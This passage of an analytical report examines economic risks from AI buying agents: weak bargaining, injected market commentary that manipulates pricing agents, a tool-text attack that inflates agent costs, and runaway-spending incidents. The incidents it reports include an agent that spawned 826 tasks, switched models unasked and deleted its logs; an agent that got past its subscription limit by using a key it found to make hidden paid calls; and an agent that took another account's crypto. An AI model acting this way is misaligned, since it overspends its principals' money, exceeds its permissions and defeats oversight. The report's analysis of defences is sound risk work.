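Sellers' agents can also be manipulated. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) used the standard market from the pricing experiments and let one seller alter how market data reached its rival's agent. Adding a gloomy remark about demand, without changing the actual figures, was enough to make the rival lower its prices. With GPT-4o agents, average profits fell from about $29 per round to less than $1. The attacker lost money as well, because it largely followed its rival's prices down, so such an attack would make sense mainly for a seller trying to drive a competitor out of business. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant to the attack.

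### A million one-cent purchases

Suppose a firm's agents make a million purchases at one cent each, for $10,000 in total. The table applies results from Zhu, Buecheler and Tang and their colleagues to these purchases.

| Source of loss | Result in the experiment | Loss over a million purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Lower skill | Weak buyers paid 2% more | $200 |
| Predictable bias | Being listed first was worth up to 3.2% of the price | up to $320 |
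| Deception | Answered questions fell from 89% to 30% | 590,000 answers, which cost $5,900 at a cent each |

The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different goods and models and the last row is the worst case. But it shows why a firm might knowingly accept a weak bargainer. A stronger model that costs 0.05 cents more per purchase would add $500 to the bill and save only $200. The seller has the advantage because it writes a persuasive description once, while the buyer pays for a model to read it every time.

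At the prices in Project Deal, a stronger model would easily be worth the money, because losing $2.45 on each of a million $20 purchases would add up to $2.45 million.

### Which losses better models reduce

Better models should reduce mistakes that don't depend on the other side's skill, such as exceeding a budget, haggling forever or always choosing the first item on a list. They also resist crude manipulation better, although attackers can use better models too.

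Bargaining losses depend on the gap in capability between the two agents. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of six Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers. If everyone upgrades, the side with the weaker model still gets the worse deal, so each side may have to upgrade just to keep up.

There is less reason to expect better models to stop preferring the first offer. Every model Bansal and colleagues tested showed this preference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some tests. These models are now a year old, so the tests need repeating with current ones.

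False claims are hardest to overcome when the buyer can't check them. Once all the scraping tools had nearly the same description, Claude Opus 5 couldn't tell from the descriptions which one worked.

### What protects the buyer

None of these experiments tested the obvious remedy for agents' preference for the first offer, which is to make them collect several offers before paying. Ordinary software could enforce a short wait and sort the offers by price. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest keeping the number of offers small. A buyer can also show its agent the same list in two orders, as Kireyev did, and treat a changed answer as a warning.

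In Affonso's simulation, replacing the biased shopping agent with an unbiased one almost eliminated the extra harm that arose when the platform and sellers learned together. Having people override half of the agent's choices helped less and still left customers 15% worse off.

Public ratings didn't prevent fraud in Wang and colleagues' second-hand market, although they had only seven days to work. A cheat can also abandon a badly rated name, as the fake sellers in Karten and colleagues' simulation did. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish what each tool has returned, which would give buyers evidence that a seller can't simply rewrite, but they haven't tested this. Telling sellers' agents to claim only what their tools return made Gemini's exaggeration mild, but the seller decides whether to include that instruction.

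These experiments didn't test escrow either, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery. Agents in the second-hand market sometimes confirmed a purchase too early, which under escrow would release the money to a dishonest seller. When the purchase is data, a simple program could check that the requested field is present before releasing the payment. This would catch an empty reply but not made-up data that looks plausible.

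Lee and Park tested two defenses for pricing agents. Deleting the added commentary restored average profits with GPT-4o to about $23 per round, roughly the competitive level, but in a real market this could also delete useful news. Limiting the victim's prices raised profits to only about $4, and made losses worse with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Giving everyone a strong agent would narrow the gap in bargaining. In Project Deal, Opus sellers received an average of $18.63 from Opus buyers and $24.18 from Haiku buyers, though the two groups of buyers didn't buy the same goods. Equal access to strong models wouldn't have helped in the market for scraping tools, where every buyer already had one.

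## Cases of runaway spending

An agent that can't stop buying can, even at fair prices, cost its principal thousands of dollars in an hour, whereas one that bargains badly overpays by a few percent on each purchase. Most documented cases involve usage-based bills for cloud computing or language models, not payments between agents.

The press reports the striking cases, and none of the sources on them gives a rate per agent or per job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, cites a survey by the vendor WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies said some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, but that figure includes projects whose costs people had underestimated.

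### Retry loops

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes the fastest loss, which Churchill (2026) retells in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. When the agent encountered a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to repair the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid API calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases. The company's name isn't public, and it isn't clear whether the cloud provider waived any of the bill.

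The 15,000 calls cost about $3.30 each. At one cent each, they would have cost $150, so the high price per call contributed as much to the bill as the loop did.

Agents can also waste money while they wait. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines 3,808 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and finds that 52 of them used half of the input tokens. In these sessions the user had set a goal, and the software restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. An agent waiting for another program to finish therefore kept checking on it, rereading hundreds of thousands of tokens each time.

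A faulty update can make many people overspend at once. In June 2026, some Codex users found that a single message used up their whole allowance. According to Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), OpenAI traced this to a combination of faults, including too many automatic code reviews and repeated background retries. OpenAI undid the changes and reset users' limits twice within 48 hours, so it bore much of the cost.

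### Agents that start other agents

The largest reported spending figure, $78,000, is also the least certain. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that on July 10 a user asked Codex to check the interface of one product module. The agent started 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and moved on to server infrastructure, audits and release work. The user had set no spending limits. The agent deleted most of its logs, so nobody can fully reconstruct what it did.

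The $78,000 is an estimate based on tokens, not a published invoice. It isn't clear how long the tasks ran or who paid. A better documented bill provides a way to check the estimate.

dev112 (2026), in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes dividing a job of analyzing images and videos among ten Codex sessions. Each session was supposed to keep working until its part was done. One of them reached the limit of dev112's subscription. It then wrote programs that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service, using a key it found in the project folder. In one day they made 1,917 requests, used 62.2 million tokens and cost about $453. They also ran up charges with Google, though dev112 couldn't separate these from the ordinary costs of an app that used the same key.

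The agent's own request log didn't include these calls, because they came from programs the agent had written. The developer found them on the billing page. OpenAI's support team closed the first request without compensation, so dev112 paid.

This works out to $7.28 per million tokens. Cross reports 147.9 billion tokens for 104 of the 826 tasks, which would cost more than $1 million at that price. The $78,000 estimate is plausible only if most of those tokens came from rereading stored text, which is billed at a lower price, or if the counters recorded the same tokens many times.

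A chain of agents can exceed what the first principal intended even if every agent obeys its limit. Suppose a principal allows each agent to spend $10. The first agent starts ten helpers, and each helper starts ten more. There are now

1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents

and together they can spend $1,110. No single agent has gone over $10, so a check on individual agents finds nothing wrong.

The remedy is to deduct each helper's allowance from the allowance of the agent that started it. The first agent could give ten helpers $1 each, and the total would stay at $10. This stalls some work, because one helper may run out of money halfway through its task while another has 80 cents left over.

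If the helpers belong to other firms and quote fixed prices, the first principal can't lose more than the $10 either. It can lose more if a helper bills for whatever it spends, or if two agents keep buying from each other with only a limit on each purchase. In the cases above, the spending came from one owner's agents, and a better agent or a working cap would have prevented it. These cases are therefore better evidence of individual mistakes than of a market that fails while every agent works as intended.

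### Misjudged scale

In May 2026, someone using the name JertLinc told an agent to index DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practice internet engineering. The agent had a deadline the following week and access to JertLinc's account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) documents what followed.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second with backup capacity, and rented five servers with 48 processors each. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The agent then deployed the same setup several times, which duplicated the servers. Cross's *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (2026) attributes most of the bill to the repeated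 deployments, which followed errors during deployment.

JertLinc noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent would probably have rented a smaller server, but it would still have had unlimited access to the account.

Lichtenberg reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, saw at dinner that a weekend of coding with an AI agent had cost him $1,000. His wallet charged his card $1,000 whenever it ran empty, which removed the limit that a prepaid balance would have set. Jenkins blamed the agent's mistakes for much of the waste, but also his own habit of asking for "more of that" until the project had gone somewhere he didn't want.

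### Costs that a counterparty inflates

The other party to a transaction can also make an agent spend more. Members of DN42 did this for fun, and Lan Tian's post describes attempts to waste the agent's outgoing traffic and trap it in endless text.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tests an attack that is harder to detect. The researchers changed the text that an outside tool showed to an agent, but not what the tool did. The agent then made a long series of needless calls before giving the right answer. Across six language models, the attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026). Ordinary filters seldom detected it because the tool's replies looked normal and the task succeeded.

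The 658-fold increase was the highest, reached after the researchers had tuned the text to raise costs. It would raise the price of a query from a tenth of a cent to 66 cents. A principal who checks only the answer would find nothing wrong, but comparing the bill with the cost of similar jobs would reveal the problem.

In this experiment, the extra money would go to the company that supplies the buyer's language model, so the tool's owner would gain nothing except the harm to the buyer. A seller that charges per call has a more direct motive, because it could spread one answer over 50 one-cent calls and collect 50 cents. Its payment record would look like that of a seller whose customer wanted to make many calls.

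### Spending rate and time to detection

A simple model covers all four causes:

loss = spending rate × time until someone stops it

If a cap reliably halts the spending, the loss is either this amount or the cap, whichever is smaller.

| Case | Bill | Time before someone noticed | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | about $50,000 | under an hour | more than $50,000 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531 | about a day | $272 |
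| Self-refilling wallet | $1,000 | within a weekend | at least $21 |

Low prices slow runaway spending. An agent that buys a one-cent page every second spends $36 an hour, or $864 a day, about as much as the accounting agent spent every minute. A firm with a thousand such agents could still lose $864,000 in a day if the same fault affected all of them.

The rate isn't constant when agents start other agents. Suppose spending begins at $6 per ten minutes and doubles every ten minutes. The loss after an hour is

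6 + 12 + 24 + 48 + 96 + 192 = $378

and after two hours it is $24,570. At a steady rate it would have been $36 and $72. Noticing an hour earlier therefore saves far more when a chain of agents is growing than when one agent is stuck.

### Alerts and caps

The next table applies the model to two of the cases, assuming that each agent spent at a steady rate.

| Control | Loss from accounting agent | Loss from DN42 scan |
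|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $6,531 |
| Alert, with a response half an hour into the run | $25,000 | $136 |
| Cap of $100, enforced before each charge | about $100 | about $100 |
| Refund of 71%, as AWS gave for the scan | $14,500 | $1,894 |

Alerts don't stall any work, but they depend on current data and on someone being awake to respond. According to InfoQ, AWS's budget alerts rely on cost data that can be up to 24 hours old. AWS's record of a server starting appears within minutes, so an alert based on that record could have caught the DN42 scan early. For the accounting agent, even a half-hour delay would have been too long.

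A cap stops runaway spending of every kind, whether from a faulty agent or theft, if it blocks further charges once the limit is reached. Some caps let charges continue. The developer whose agent found the key had set a monthly limit of $600 and received a bill for $812. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who used a leaked key to run up more than $18,000 in charges overnight, despite a $1,400 spending cap. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

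Churchill recommends checking total spending before each paid action. A system that approves many calls at once can still exceed its spending cap. If 100 calls at $3.30 each are already under way when the total reaches the cap, they push spending $330 over it.

A cap also has to cover every way the agent can pay. The subscription limit in dev112's case worked, but the agent could also access a second account. A wallet with a fixed balance that doesn't refill automatically is a good but imperfect cap for x402 payments. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports on a test in which an agent took someone else's funds to pay network fees.

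A cap interrupts work once it is reached. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, Doom666 lost a week's allowance to one faulty session. The cap kept the loss from growing, but no allowance remained for other tasks that week.

Suppose a firm's jobs usually cost $10, and one in 20 legitimately costs more than $20. A $20 cap would interrupt 50 of every 1,000 jobs. If a person paid $25 an hour takes 12 minutes to review and restart each one, the interruptions cost $250. A runaway job as bad as the DN42 scan costs about $6,500 more than the cap allows, so the cap saves money if more than one job in 26,000 runs away like that. The interruptions cost more if they happen at night and the work waits until morning.

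### Limits on sellers and purposes

A spending limit per seller stops any one seller from stretching a purchase over hundreds of calls. In the cases above, nearly all the money went to one or two suppliers, so such a limit would have worked much like an overall cap. It would do less in a market of one-cent services, where an agent stuck in a loop can spread its purchases over many sellers and a dishonest seller can collect under many names. It also doesn't cover the extra model costs in *Beyond Max Tokens*, which the buyer pays to someone other than the seller. And it blocks honest bulk orders. With a limit of $1 per seller, an agent that needs 500 pages from one good scraping service has to stop after 100.

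A user could sign an authorization, such as an AP2 mandate, that allows an agent to spend $20 on checking an interface. A seller of server time would then have grounds to refuse the agent's order, which would have helped against the kind of expansion Cross describes. The mandate would also need a limit on total spending, because x402 itself doesn't cap repeated payments.

Authorizations also work only where sellers require them. An ordinary access key lets any program that holds it spend money, and the programs in dev112's case never reached a step where someone could refuse. One reply to the post suggests that users approve a fixed amount for each task before an agent moves from a subscription to paid calls. The agent would then have to stop whenever a job changes for a good reason, which would bring back the repeated human approvals that discouraged earlier micropayments.

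### Refunds and reversible payments

Refunds can reduce the loss after a runaway loop, but so far they have depended on the supplier's goodwill. AWS gave up 71% of the DN42 bill and OpenAI reset its users' limits, while dev112 got nothing back. Jenkins complained that there was "no refund button" in Claude. An agent that has bought 15,000 pages over x402 is in a weaker position, because it would have to ask every seller for a refund.

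A payment system could instead hold each payment for a day and let the buyer cancel it during that time. The buyer could keep working as usual, but the seller would risk a buyer using the data and then canceling. Sellers would also have to wait for their money, so a small scraping service that pays for its computing out of each day's sales might have to turn customers away until the first payments arrived.
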